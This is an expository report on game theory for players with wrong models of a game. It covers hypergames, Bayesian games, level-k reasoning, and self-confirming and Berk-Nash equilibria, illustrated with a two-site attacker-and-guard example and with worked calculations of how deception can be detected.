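# Deception in games where one player has the wrong model and the mismatch can be detected

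## The problem and a small example

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its textbook models assume that the players agree about who takes part, what each can do, and how much each wants every outcome. Real opponents often disagree about these things. An army may not realise that its enemy can cross a certain forest, and a company may badly misjudge what a rival wants. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) traces models of such disagreement back to the analysis of past conflicts in the late 1970s, and reviews 49 studies that use them in fields including cybersecurity, robotics and communications.

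A player with the wrong model of a game tends to choose badly, and an opponent who knows of the error can exploit it. But the misled player can also use the model to predict how the opponent will behave, and a failed prediction is a clue that the model is wrong. The opponent may in turn infer the error from the misled player's odd choices. Detection is difficult mostly because sensible players in many games act partly at random, so odd play may be due to chance.

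### Two sites and one guard

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants that outcome. In this example, an attacker picks one of two sites, A or B, to attack, and at the same moment a guard picks one to defend. Each site is worth 3. The guard loses 3 and the attacker gains 3 if the attacked site is undefended; otherwise neither gains or loses anything. The players repeat this game over a series of rounds. The table shows the guard's loss in one round, which is also the attacker's gain.

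| | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard defends A | 0 | 3 |
| Guard defends B | 3 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as "always defend A". A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against what the opponent is doing. If the guard always defends A, the attacker's best response is to hit B every time, and the guard loses 3 a round. The guard does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing an action at random each round, using a set probability for each. Payoffs are then averages weighted by those probabilities.

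Let p be the probability that the guard defends A. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it gains 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on B gains 3p. The attacker will choose the site with the larger average gain, so the guard wants to make that larger gain as small as possible. It is smallest when the two gains are equal, at p = 1/2, where each is 1.5. Similarly, an attacker who hits each site half the time gains 1.5 a round on average wherever the guard stands. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

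The figure of 1.5 is also a guarantee. A player's security value is the payoff that player can be sure of whatever the opponent does. The guard can limit its average loss to 1.5 a round (a payoff of −1.5), and the attacker can secure an average gain of at least 1.5. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two guarantees always match in zero-sum games with finitely many actions. The guard can therefore play by flipping a coin, without predicting the attacker, but it does need the right numbers in the table.

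### The guard's mistake

Suppose the guard believes that B is worth only 1 and assumes the attacker does too. The guard is then solving a perceived game, the game as one player believes it to be, which differs from the true game. Hypergames, the models in the survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues, include a perceived game for every player. In the guard's version, an attack on A gains 3(1 − p) as before, but an attack on B gains p. These are equal at p = 3/4, so the guard defends A in three rounds out of four.

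Let q be the probability the guard assigns to an attack on B. By the guard's numbers, the guard loses q on average when at A and 3(1 − q) when at B. In equilibrium these losses must be equal, so q = 3/4. The guard therefore expects an attack on B in three rounds out of four and an average loss of 0.75 per round. B draws most of the attacks, although it is less valuable, because the guard is mostly at A.

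The real attacker knows that both sites are worth 3. Against this guard, an attack on A earns 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 on average and an attack on B earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25, so the attacker's best response is to attack B every round. The guard then loses an average of 2.25 per round, compared with 1.5 in the true equilibrium and the 0.75 the guard expects.

The guard's only mistake is the value of B. If B were worth 1, defending A three times in four would cap the expected loss at 0.75. Because B is worth 3, the same strategy caps it at 2.25, and the attacker causes that loss by always attacking B.

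The example needs one more assumption. The guard sees at once which site the attacker hits but learns the true losses only later, like a warehouse owner who counts the stock once a quarter. Until then, the guard can record losses only at the believed values. After a hundred attacks, all on B, the guard will have been elsewhere for about 75 of them and will have recorded a loss of about 75, as forecast, while the true loss is about 225. The recorded losses would match the forecast under any other pattern of attacks too, because the guard's mix makes them average 0.75 a round whichever site the attacker hits. The guard can detect the mismatch only from the choice of sites, having expected about 75 attacks on B and seen 100.

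### Wrong is not the same as uncertain

A guard who was merely unsure what B was worth would be in a better position. Suppose this guard gave a 90% probability to a value of 1 and a 10% probability to a value of 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. After a single report that a raid on B had caused a loss of 3, the unsure guard would be certain that B was worth 3. The guard in the example gives the value 3 no probability, and zero times anything is zero. When the true losses are finally reported, the guard in the example will see a number that was supposed to be impossible, and Bayes' rule can't produce revised probabilities because there will be only zeros to rescale.

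*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) defines the distinction formally. A learner's model is misspecified if the support of the prior (roughly, the set of possibilities with some starting probability) leaves out the true distribution of outcomes. Otherwise the model is correctly specified, however unsure the learner may be. A standard theorem guarantees that a Bayesian learner's beliefs eventually settle, but, as *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains, this guarantee holds only under the learner's own probabilities. If the truth lies outside the support, beliefs may not settle on the truth, or settle at all.

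Some papers with "deception" in their titles model only uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) studies a sender who knows some fact and a receiver who does not. One example is an attacker who feeds false satellite coordinates to a drone. Everything else in the game is common knowledge, including what the sender wants and the penalty for lying, so the receiver is uncertain about the fact but has the correct model of the game. Over some ranges of the fact, the sender always sends the same message. The receiver then knows only that the truth lies somewhere in the range and picks the guess that is best on average.

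A player can be wrong about the opponent's available moves as well as about payoffs. The example in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) is a small football match on a grid, where one player can jump two cells at once and the other believes that only single steps exist. A player can also be wrong about how the opponent behaves. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) gives players only coarse knowledge of the opponent's strategy. They might know how often an opponent makes a certain move overall, but not that the opponent makes it early on and stops later.

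### Deception and bluffing

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining deception as causing people to believe something untrue, and illustrates it with the pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money. The attacker might have caused the guard's error by planting papers that made B look empty, or the guard might have misjudged the site. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) uses "deception" for errors that another player causes and "misperception" for those that come from a player's own bias. The origin of the error makes no difference to the attacker's choice of target, so this report uses "deceiver" for an informed player who either caused the error or only exploits it.

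A player can bluff even when both players understand the game. In Kuhn poker, a three-card toy version of poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the first player may then bet one more chip. In equilibrium, the first player bets with the lowest card a third as often as with the highest. An opponent who holds the middle card knows that one bet in four is a bluff. Calling risks one chip to win the three in the pot, so calling and folding are equally good on average. The opponent may be wrong about this hand, but still understands the game and knows how often the first player bluffs.

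Ahmadi and colleagues make the same distinction. They don't consider play deceptive if it follows a fixed mixed strategy that the opponent knows, and they count randomising only as unpredictability. One way to test for deception is to imagine that the attacker announces the plan in advance. An attacker who hits each site half the time would still get 1.5 a round after announcing it. Announcing "always B" would bring the guard to B every time and leave the attacker with nothing, so the 2.25 depends on the guard believing something false.

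Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a broader definition, under which an act is deceptive if some other available act would have left the audience with beliefs closer to the truth. By that standard, fully rational players can deceive each other in equilibrium, and the poker bluff is a typical case. Sobel's definition is sensible for studying communication. The narrower one suits the study of detection, because a player who understands the game has nothing to detect when an opponent's bluffs occur, over many hands, as often as the equilibrium predicts.

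The narrower sense also explains how feints can succeed regularly, which equilibrium theory does not. Before D-Day in 1944 the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans over-defended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2019) treats this as a two-site game in *Deceived while Rational*, while acknowledging that the real history was much more complex. The fake army was a message between enemies that took few resources to send. If it gave the Germans useful information about the landing, they would defend better, which would hurt the Allies, so the Allies would prefer to send an uninformative message. In any equilibrium, therefore, the Germans ignore the message. A single feint might still succeed by luck, since a defender who mixes is often in the wrong place, but feints that succeed regularly require a defender with a wrong idea of the other side. Crawford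 (2003) had already included such defenders in the model in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, where rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

### Who notices what

A mismatch is a difference between the play a model predicts and the play somebody observes. Detection occurs when a player's evidence of a mismatch passes a threshold that player has set. The two players in the example can detect different mismatches.

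The guard can notice that the attacker does not fit the guard's model, and in some games a single move is enough. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) concerns a network attacker who misreads the situation and learns of the error as soon as the defender does something that no rational defender would do in the game the attacker perceives. Conversely, in *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), a player who has hidden decoys makes no move that contradicts what the opponent believes. In the guard's case no single move can be a contradiction, because an attack on B is the most likely event in any round and only a long run of them looks strange. Since evidence has to build up, Shi and colleagues allow for a delay between when a deceiver departs from the predicted play and when the opponent detects it. A guard with a low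 threshold will react sooner but will also raise more false alarms about attackers who are playing as predicted. Even a correct detection tells the guard only that the model does not fit. The attacker might value B more than the guard supposed, or might just be playing badly.

The attacker can notice that the guard has the wrong model without any inside information, because every raid reveals where the guard stood. Defending A in three rounds out of four makes no sense when the sites are equally valuable. The guard need not be careless, since Trencsenyi and colleagues stress that a choice can look irrational to an opponent and still be rational in the chooser's own game. The attacker can even infer the error from the pattern. If the guard plays the equilibrium of some perceived game, the three-to-one ratio of defences equals the ratio of the values the guard has in mind, so the guard believes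 A is worth three times as much as B.

Once the attacker has begun to exploit the error, it also has to watch whether the deception still works. Military planners call this feedback, and they decide in advance which reactions would show that the enemy believes the story and which would be grounds for dropping it. Hitting B every round earns the attacker 3p, where p is still the probability that the guard defends A, so it beats the equilibrium payoff of 1.5 only while the guard is at A more than half the time. If the guard moves to B for good, the attacker earns nothing. The attacker has to estimate p from the guard's random choices, and two foiled raids on B in a row will happen one time in sixteen even if the guard suspects nothing.

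## Writing down what each player believes

In the example, the guard loses 2.25 a round because the guard thinks B is worth 1 and the attacker knows this. Neither fact appears in the payoff table. Game theorists have several ways to model such beliefs, and the choice matters for detection because some models let a player be wrong, while others only let a player be uncertain.

### Hypergames

According to Kovach, Gibson and Lamont's *Hypergame Theory* (2015), Peter Bennett coined the word "hypergame" in 1977. Bennett gave each player a separate perceived game, which specifies who the players are, what moves each can make and what each wants. Players choose their moves based on their perceived games, and those moves are then played together in the real one. In 1979 Bennett and Malcolm Dando used the idea to analyse the fall of France in 1940, when the main German attack came through the Ardennes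 forest, a route that French planners had largely discounted. Bennett called an unexpected outcome of this sort a strategic surprise.

*Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame* (Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues, 2016) lists the errors a player can make, which are misreading part of the game, leaving out something real, and including something that does not exist. An employee who sends source code to a spy posing as a colleague has misread a player. Someone who installs a photo editor that secretly uploads keystrokes has left out a move. An administrator who suspects sabotage after a false virus alarm has added a move that did not happen. The guard in the example has misread the attacker's preferences.

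Hypergame papers have traditionally ranked outcomes from best to worst without assigning them numbers. A ranking is enough for choosing between fixed moves, but calculating the guard's three-in-four mix requires averaging numerical payoffs. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima added mixed strategies and numerical payoffs in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*.

Each layer of beliefs about other players' beliefs adds a level to the hypergame. At level 0 everyone sees the same game. At level 1 the players see different games, but each assumes that the others share their view. At level 2 at least one player knows that their games differ, and at level 3 at least one player knows that another player knows this.

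The guard example is a level-2 hypergame. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) has a compact notation for such cases. With g for the guard and a for the attacker, p(g, G) is the game G as the guard perceives it, and p(ag, G) is what the attacker thinks the guard perceives. The example needs four entries.

| Perceived game | Whose view it is | Value of A | Value of B |
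|---|---|---|---|
| p(a, G) | The attacker's | 3 | 3 |
| p(g, G) | The guard's | 3 | 1 |
| p(ag, G) | The guard's, as the attacker pictures it | 3 | 1 |
| p(ga, G) | The attacker's, as the guard pictures it | 3 | 1 |

The guard knows of only one game, so the guard finds the equilibrium of p(g, G) and defends A in three rounds out of four. The attacker derives the guard's strategy from p(ag, G), then uses the payoffs in p(a, G) to find the best response, which is to hit B every time.

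If one entry changed so that the attacker thought the guard valued both sites at 3, the hypergame would drop to level 1. The attacker would hit each site half the time, and the guard would lose 1.5 a round, the same as in the true equilibrium. In this game, the guard's mistake adds no loss until the attacker learns of it. If instead the guard has discovered B's real value and knows the attacker has not heard about this, the hypergame is level 3. The guard predicts a raid on B, defends B, and loses nothing until the attacker finds out.

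### Solving a hypergame

Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3 in their survey, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further. In *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (2014), Sasaki objects that any fixed stopping point is arbitrary, since a player's choice at the last level depends on what that player expects the others to do, which adds another level. Sasaki also questions the usual assumption that players at the bottom level reach an equilibrium. Players who share a correct picture of the game and all know that everyone is rational are guaranteed only to pick rationalizable actions, which may not form an equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to something the opponent might do, which is itself a best response to something the player might do, and so on without end.

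An action is subjectively rationalizable if it passes the same test when each step of the chain is checked in the perceived game for that step. The guard's action must be a best response, in the guard's own game, to an attack that is a best response in the game the guard thinks the attacker sees, and so on. Nobody can check every step of an endless chain, but Sasaki proved that this isn't necessary if, from some level downwards, a player believes that everyone shares one game. The ordinary rationalizable actions of that game can then replace the rest of the chain. The guard believes this from the start.

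Sometimes the test leaves only one choice. In an example from Trencsenyi and colleagues, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and one of them does not know that scissors exists. In that player's game, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so paper is the only rationalizable choice. An opponent who knows this will choose scissors and win.

In the guard's game the test doesn't rule out any action, because each one is a best response to another. Defending A is best against a raid on A, and raiding A is best when the guard is at B. Defending B is best against a raid on B, and raiding B is best when the guard is at A. The three-in-four forecast therefore depends on the guard also playing an equilibrium of the perceived game. A modeller who observes a different ratio can't tell from that ratio alone whether the guard has different values in mind or is not playing an equilibrium.

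Some hypergames have no subjectively rationalizable action. For example, if the guard thinks the attacker plans to use a tunnel, but the guard's own table has no entry for a tunnel, the guard can't work out a best response. Sasaki shows that such an action always exists if players include in their own games every move that they think an opponent considers available. If the guard doesn't believe the tunnel exists, the table can still include a raid through it, with a gain of zero.

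It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows for certain what the guard wrongly believes. Russell Vane's hypergame normal form, which Kovach and colleagues describe, relaxes it. This is a payoff table from one player's point of view, with an added list of the strategies the opponent may be using and a probability for each. Suppose the attacker is 80% sure that the guard defends A in three rounds out of four, and gives a 20% chance to the coin flip. The guard is then at A with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and hitting B every time should earn 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 a round. Vane then adjusts for g, the probability the player gives to being outguessed:

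value of a strategy = (1 − g) × expected payoff + g × worst-case payoff

"Always B" earns zero in the worst case, when the guard waits at B. Hitting each site half the time earns 1.5 whatever happens. "Always B" is therefore better when 2.1 × (1 − g) is more than 1.5, or when g is below about 0.29. The modeller has to supply g, and the answer can depend heavily on it.

### How researchers use hypergames

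Trencsenyi and colleagues found 380 works on hypergames in an April 2026 search. They kept the 49 in which the hypergame guides a modelled agent's choices, and dropped those in which it only helps an analyst explain a conflict. Thirty-six of the 49 use layered games in Bennett's style, 11 use Vane's table and two combine them. All the works that use Vane's table are about cybersecurity, which is also the largest field overall. Thirty-three of the 49 model repeated play, whereas early work mostly analysed single past decisions.

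Of the 49 works, 22 are purely theoretical. The survey counts 15 as practical, meaning that their authors tested a deployable system in realistic simulations. Nine of these 15 simplify the theory, for example by keeping the perceived games and dropping the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. Two pairs of authors account for nearly a third of the 49 works, so some of these patterns may reflect the habits of a few research groups.

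The survey also found no general-purpose language for describing hypergames. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) offers one for two-player games up to level 2. Given the real game and a surprising outcome, a program searches for perceived games that would have made both players' choices rational. There may be many such games. For example, an attacker who always hits B may not care about A, or may think the guard can't reach B. The modeller can add constraints to shorten the list, but the outcome alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is true.

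### Bayesian games

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced the standard model of players who lack information, which is older than hypergames. In a Bayesian game, each player has one of several possible types. A type fixes the player's payoffs and the probabilities the player gives to the other players' types. Players know their own type but not the others'. Modellers usually assume a common prior, a single probability distribution over all combinations of types, from which every player's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule. Because the prior includes the true combination, players may be unsure of each other's types but still have a correct model of the game.

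Suppose again that the guard gives a 10% chance to B being worth 3, and that the attacker knows both the real value and the guard's doubt. In the first round this guard also does best to defend A three times out of four. Averaged over the guard's probabilities for the two values, that strategy loses 0.9, while a coin flip would lose 1.5.

The guard's doubt starts to matter after the first round. In equilibrium, an attacker who values B at 3 always hits it in the first round, and one who values it at 1 hits it with probability two-thirds. A first-round raid on B is therefore weak evidence for the higher value, raising the guard's probability of that value from 10% to 14%. If the attacker treats each round as the last, three more raids on B raise it to 21%, 33% and 56%. Once it is above one half, the guard's best strategy is the coin flip. The unsure guard reaches that point after four raids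 by ordinary updating, without a special test for deception.

An attacker who thought ahead would not hit B every round, because each raid reveals information. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) solve a game in which the informed player faces this trade-off. Here the informed player is the defender, who protects one of two assets on a four-by-four grid. The attacker does not know which asset is real, but both players know the odds, 20% for asset 0 and 80% for asset 1. At each step the attacker moves along the grid while the defender openly sends one unit of resources to one of the assets. The defender gains 1 for every unit sent to the real asset before the attacker reaches either one, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. A unit sent to the decoy earns nothing but may mislead the attacker.

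In equilibrium the defender sends the first unit to asset 0 with probability 0.71 if asset 0 is real, and with probability 0.16 if it is the decoy. When the attacker sees a unit go to asset 0, Bayes' rule raises the probability that asset 0 is real from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) ≈ 0.53.

For the next few steps the defender keeps sending units to asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the attacker learns nothing more. The attacker then reaches a square where the routes divide. Going to asset 0 gives the defender −19 if that asset is real and 1 if it is not. Going to asset 1 gives the defender 4 if asset 0 is real and −25 if it is not. The defender's opening odds lead the attacker to believe that asset 0 is real with probability 0.53, at which both routes give the defender about −9.6 on average and the attacker has no reason to prefer either.

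The attacker's beliefs depend on the defender's strategy, and the defender's best strategy depends on the attacker's beliefs. Pan and colleagues avoid alternating between the two by solving directly for the joint probability of each real asset and each history of play. This makes all the conditions linear, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the strategy. The size of the problem can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

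The defender averages −16.68, which is 19% better than the −20.6 it would average if both players knew which asset was real. A defender who always supplied the real asset would also average −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker. But an attacker who adapted to that strategy would learn which asset was real from the first unit, and the defender's average would fall back to −20.6.

The attacker's model is correct throughout, although Pan and colleagues call this purposeful deception. If the first unit goes to asset 1, the attacker's probability for asset 0 falls to about 0.08, but the attacker's two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 0.2. The defender can shift the attacker's belief in a single game but can't bias it over many games, so the attacker has no mismatch to detect. Ahmadi and colleagues wouldn't count the defender's play as deception, just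 as they wouldn't count the poker bluff.

### Turning a hypergame into a Bayesian game

Bayesian games can also describe a player who is wrong about the game, if the modeller gives up the common prior. Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, follow an argument of Harsanyi's to show how to convert any level-1 hypergame into a Bayesian game. If a player thinks another is not taking part, the modeller adds the other player to that perceived game with a "stay out" move. If a player thinks a move is impossible, the modeller adds the move and gives whoever chooses it an extremely low payoff. All the perceived games now have the same players and moves and differ only in their payoffs. Each version of a player's payoffs becomes a type, and each type is certain that the others see the same game.

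A similar construction with three types handles the level-2 guard example. The first type is the guard, who values B at 1 and is certain that the attacker does too. The second is the attacker the guard imagines, who values B at 1. The third is the real attacker, who values B at 3 and is certain about the guard's mistake. The equilibrium strategies are the same as before. The guard defends A three times out of four, the imaginary attacker hits B three times out of four, and the real attacker always hits B.

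Sasaki and Kijima prove that this agreement holds for level-1 hypergames in general. The outcomes in which each player plays their part of some equilibrium of the game they perceive match the Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which every type does the best it can given its beliefs.

Converting the hypergame to a Bayesian game has two drawbacks. The guard gives zero probability to the attacker's actual type, so no common prior can produce both the guard's beliefs and the real situation, and results that depend on a common prior no longer apply. The Bayesian game also treats the full list of types as common knowledge, so formally the guard knows that an attacker could value B at 3 but has ruled this out. In the hypergame, only the analyst sees all the perceived games. Sasaki later wrote that the conversion requires players to be aware of every relevant possibility.

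Bakker and colleagues add that some hypergame concepts have no Bayesian counterpart, in particular stability under misperception. An outcome is stable if every player does what the others expect even though their perceived games differ, so nobody has a reason to reconsider. This concept is important for detection. Either form works for calculating strategies, but the hypergame is the safer choice for studying how a player discovers an error, because it separates what the player has considered from what the modeller knows.

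### Limited depth of reasoning

A player can have all the payoffs right and still be wrong about how the opponent thinks. In a level-k model, a level-0 player acts at random or out of habit, a level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. If a level-0 attacker always raids A, a level-1 guard defends A, a level-2 attacker raids B and a level-3 guard defends B. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels.

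The word "level" has different meanings in hypergames and level-k models. In a level-2 hypergame, it refers to who knows that the perceived games differ, whereas a level-2 player in a level-k model reasons two steps ahead, usually about a game that everyone sees correctly. Bakker and colleagues draw the same contrast and note that level-k work could include misperceived payoffs or moves but seldom does.

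For play over many rounds, AI researchers use interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total payoff. In the interactive version, the unknown state also includes a model of the other agent, which covers its payoffs, beliefs and way of deciding. After each round, the agent works out what the other agent would have done under each possible model, gives more weight to the models that predicted well, and estimates how the other agent would have updated its own beliefs under each one.

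This nesting must be finite, so a level-k agent considers only opponents of level k − 1 or below. An opponent at level k + 1 chooses its moves by simulating a level-k agent. To represent that opponent, the level-k agent would need a complete model of itself inside its own model, with another copy inside that one, and so on forever. It therefore never considers the deeper opponent. Against that opponent, its model is misspecified even if it has the payoffs exactly right, and more data can't correct the error.

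The damage can be severe. Suppose the guard now knows that both sites are worth 3, but considers only two kinds of attacker, one who hits A three times out of four and one who hits B three times out of four. The guard starts with even odds, always defends the site where a raid seems more likely, and chooses A in a tie. The attacker can run the same calculation. In the first round it knows that the guard will be at A, so it hits B. The guard now thinks the B-lover three times as likely as the A-lover and moves to B, so the attacker hits A. The odds return to even, and the cycle starts again. The guard loses 3 every round, twice the loss from flipping a coin, while the raids split evenly between the sites and the guard's beliefs never settle. (Where beliefs and play do settle on the best of several wrong models, the result is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.)

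The guard could still notice that something is wrong, because under the guard's model the chance of being in the wrong place ten times in a row is about one in 4,300. Alon and co-authors have built an interactive-POMDP agent that checks for such anomalies.

### Moves a player has never thought of

A guard who is unaware of tunnels can't assign any probability to a tunnel, even zero, or order a search for one. This is different from a guard who has thought about tunnels and believes that the attacker can't dig one. Unawareness is hard to represent in standard models of knowledge, because a player in these models who doesn't know something always knows that they don't know it.

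In a game with unawareness, each player has their own version of the game, which contains only the moves they have thought of and can grow during play. When raiders come up through the floor, the guard adds a tunnel to his version and can reinterpret earlier events. Sasaki's *Knowledge Transfer as a Rational Choice* uses a model of this type to study what a player who knows more about the game can or cannot pass on to a less aware player before the game begins. In a zero-sum game like the guard's, an attacker with a secret tunnel never gains by mentioning it.

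The Bayesian conversion would include the tunnel in the guard's game from the start, but with a very large loss for the attacker who uses it. After a raid through the tunnel, the guard would have to conclude that the attacker wanted that loss. A guard modelled as unaware would draw the more useful conclusion that there is a tunnel. An ordinary hypergame can also leave the tunnel out of the guard's game, but it needs an extra rule for what the guard believes after seeing one.

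### Choosing a representation

Each extra layer of belief adds entries that the modeller may have to guess, so it makes sense to use the simplest model that can represent the error being studied.

| What is wrong in the model | Who knows it | Representation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one player is unsure of a fact, and the odds are correct | Both players know that one of them is unsure | Bayesian game with a common prior |
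| Payoffs, moves or players | Nobody in the game | Level-1 hypergame |
| Payoffs, moves or players | The opponent, as in the guard example | Level-2 hypergame |
| The opponent's belief that the misled player is still misled | The player who was misled and has found out | Level-3 hypergame |
| Some part of the opponent's picture, but it is not certain which | The informed player, with some probability | Hypergame normal form |
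| How many steps ahead the opponent reasons | The player who reasons further | Level-k or cognitive hierarchy model for a single round; interactive POMDP for long play |
| A move is missing that the player has never thought of and may discover during play | The player who can make the move | Game with unawareness |

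## When a wrong model survives

Players can keep a wrong model indefinitely, even when they learn from every round and nobody is trying to mislead them. In the example, the attacker raids B every round without hiding its choices, and the guard sees every raid but may still never correct its mistake.

### Play that matches every expectation

A wrong model can last because its predictions come true. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, define a stable hyper Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that is an equilibrium in every player's perceived game. In an ordinary hyper Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy only has to belong to some equilibrium of that player's perceived game, so the other players' moves may surprise them.

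Sasaki and Kijima's main example is a couple who must decide separately whether to go to a boxing match or a concert. The boy prefers boxing and the girl prefers music, but both would rather be together than apart. Suppose the boy wrongly thinks that the girl has no interest in boxing, and the girl wrongly thinks that he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert, she goes to the boxing match, and both learn that something is wrong. If only the boy is mistaken, the girl may well choose the concert, and they meet there. He is still wrong about her, but the evening goes as he expected, and later evenings may too.

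When players misperceive only each other's payoffs, every stable outcome is also an equilibrium of the corrected game, the one they would play without any misperceptions. A modeller can therefore check whether any outcome that the hypergame predicts is an equilibrium of the corrected game. If none is, at least one player will be surprised by the outcome.

Players who randomise can also meet Bakker and colleagues' condition for stability. Suppose the guard thinks that both sites are worth 1, when both are worth 3. The guard flips a coin to choose a site and expects the attacker to do the same, which the attacker does. The guard keeps this wrong model until someone reports the true losses, which average 1.5 a round instead of the expected 0.5. The guard who undervalues only B is not in a stable equilibrium, because that guard expects raids on B three times in four and sees them every time.

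In *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, an equilibrium is cognitively stable when each player keeps trusting their own model of the game, and strategically stable when no player gains by changing strategy. An equilibrium can have one property without the other. *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense* (2024) investigates which conditions give both. In moving target defence, a defender keeps changing a system's configuration, and the attacker has to guess the current one. The defender must estimate the probability the attacker assigns to each configuration, often from past records. If the estimate is off, the defender's strategy may not be what the attacker expects, which gives the attacker a reason to doubt their model.

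### Beliefs about actions nobody tries

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about the consequences of every action the player takes but may be wrong about actions the player never takes.

Suppose the guard knows that both sites are worth 3 and could also hire a dog for 1 a round. The dog would stop every raid at either site, but the guard believes it would stop none. Both players choose a site by coin flip, and everything the guard sees matches the guard's beliefs. The guard loses 1.5 a round on average, although hiring the dog would cut the loss to 1. Trying the dog for one round would correct the mistake, but the guard expects the trial to cost 1 and achieve nothing, so never tries it.

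This guard's model need not be misspecified. A player whose model is misspecified can go on experimenting forever and still be wrong.

### The best of several wrong models

In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo describe what a player with a wrong model ends up believing. Each player has a set of models of the world, which may all be wrong, and settles on the one that fits the data best. Which model fits best depends on the player's actions, because different actions produce different data.

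Let x be one of the player's actions and σ(x) the probability of choosing it. Q(y | x) is the true probability of then observing y, and Qθ(y | x) is the probability according to model θ. The misfit of model θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σx σ(x) Σy Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x)]

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence per observation against model θ when the truth is Q. The outer sum weights each action by how often the player takes it. An action the player never takes adds nothing to K, so K does not restrict beliefs about it.

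A set of strategies is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal given some belief that puts probability only on models with the smallest possible K. In an ordinary equilibrium, the belief must instead be correct.

Suppose the guard still values B at 1 and considers only two models of the attacker, who hits B a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. The attacker actually hits B every round, and the guard observes only the site. The true probability of B is 1, so K is ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.29 for the three-quarters model and ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39 for the one-quarter model. The difference is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so each raid triples the odds in favour of the three-quarters model. A guard who began with even odds would reach 59,049 to 1 after ten raids.

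A guard who expects raids on B three times in four is indifferent between defending the two sites, so defending A in three rounds out of four is as good as any other choice under that model. The attacker's best reply is still to hit B every round, which produces the same data that led the guard to the model. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and the guard loses 2.25 a round in it. Because the guard is indifferent, defending A at any other rate above one half also gives an equilibrium, since the attacker would still hit B every round. The guard's loss in these equilibria ranges from just over 1.5 to 3 a round.

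The guard in the previous section who knew the value of both sites had the same two models, but that guard's beliefs never settled. That game also has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the guard gives the two models equal probability and both players flip coins, but play never reaches it. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if play settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium (strictly, one of a game with slightly disturbed payoffs), but they do not prove that it will settle.

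The results also require that, for every possible outcome, the player has at least one model that allows it. The stocktake breaks this condition. K is then infinite for every model, so the guard has no best-fitting model. The equilibrium therefore describes the guard only until the stocktake reveals the true losses.

A wrong model can survive even without an opponent. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, give or take about 1. The monopolist believes that sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5. The right values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges. If the monopolist always charges 10, the models that fit best imply that 2 would earn more. If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit implies that 10 would earn more. In the only equilibrium,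 the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one, and believes that a is 40 and b is 10/3. Under that belief, both prices seem to earn about 67, but the low price actually earns 68 and the high one 20.

Another example is an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The comments have no effect, and each performance is an independent draw. The next performance is usually better after a very bad one and worse after a very good one. The instructor does not allow for this and concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. More teaching produces more of the same evidence, and in equilibrium the instructor criticises even some above-average work.

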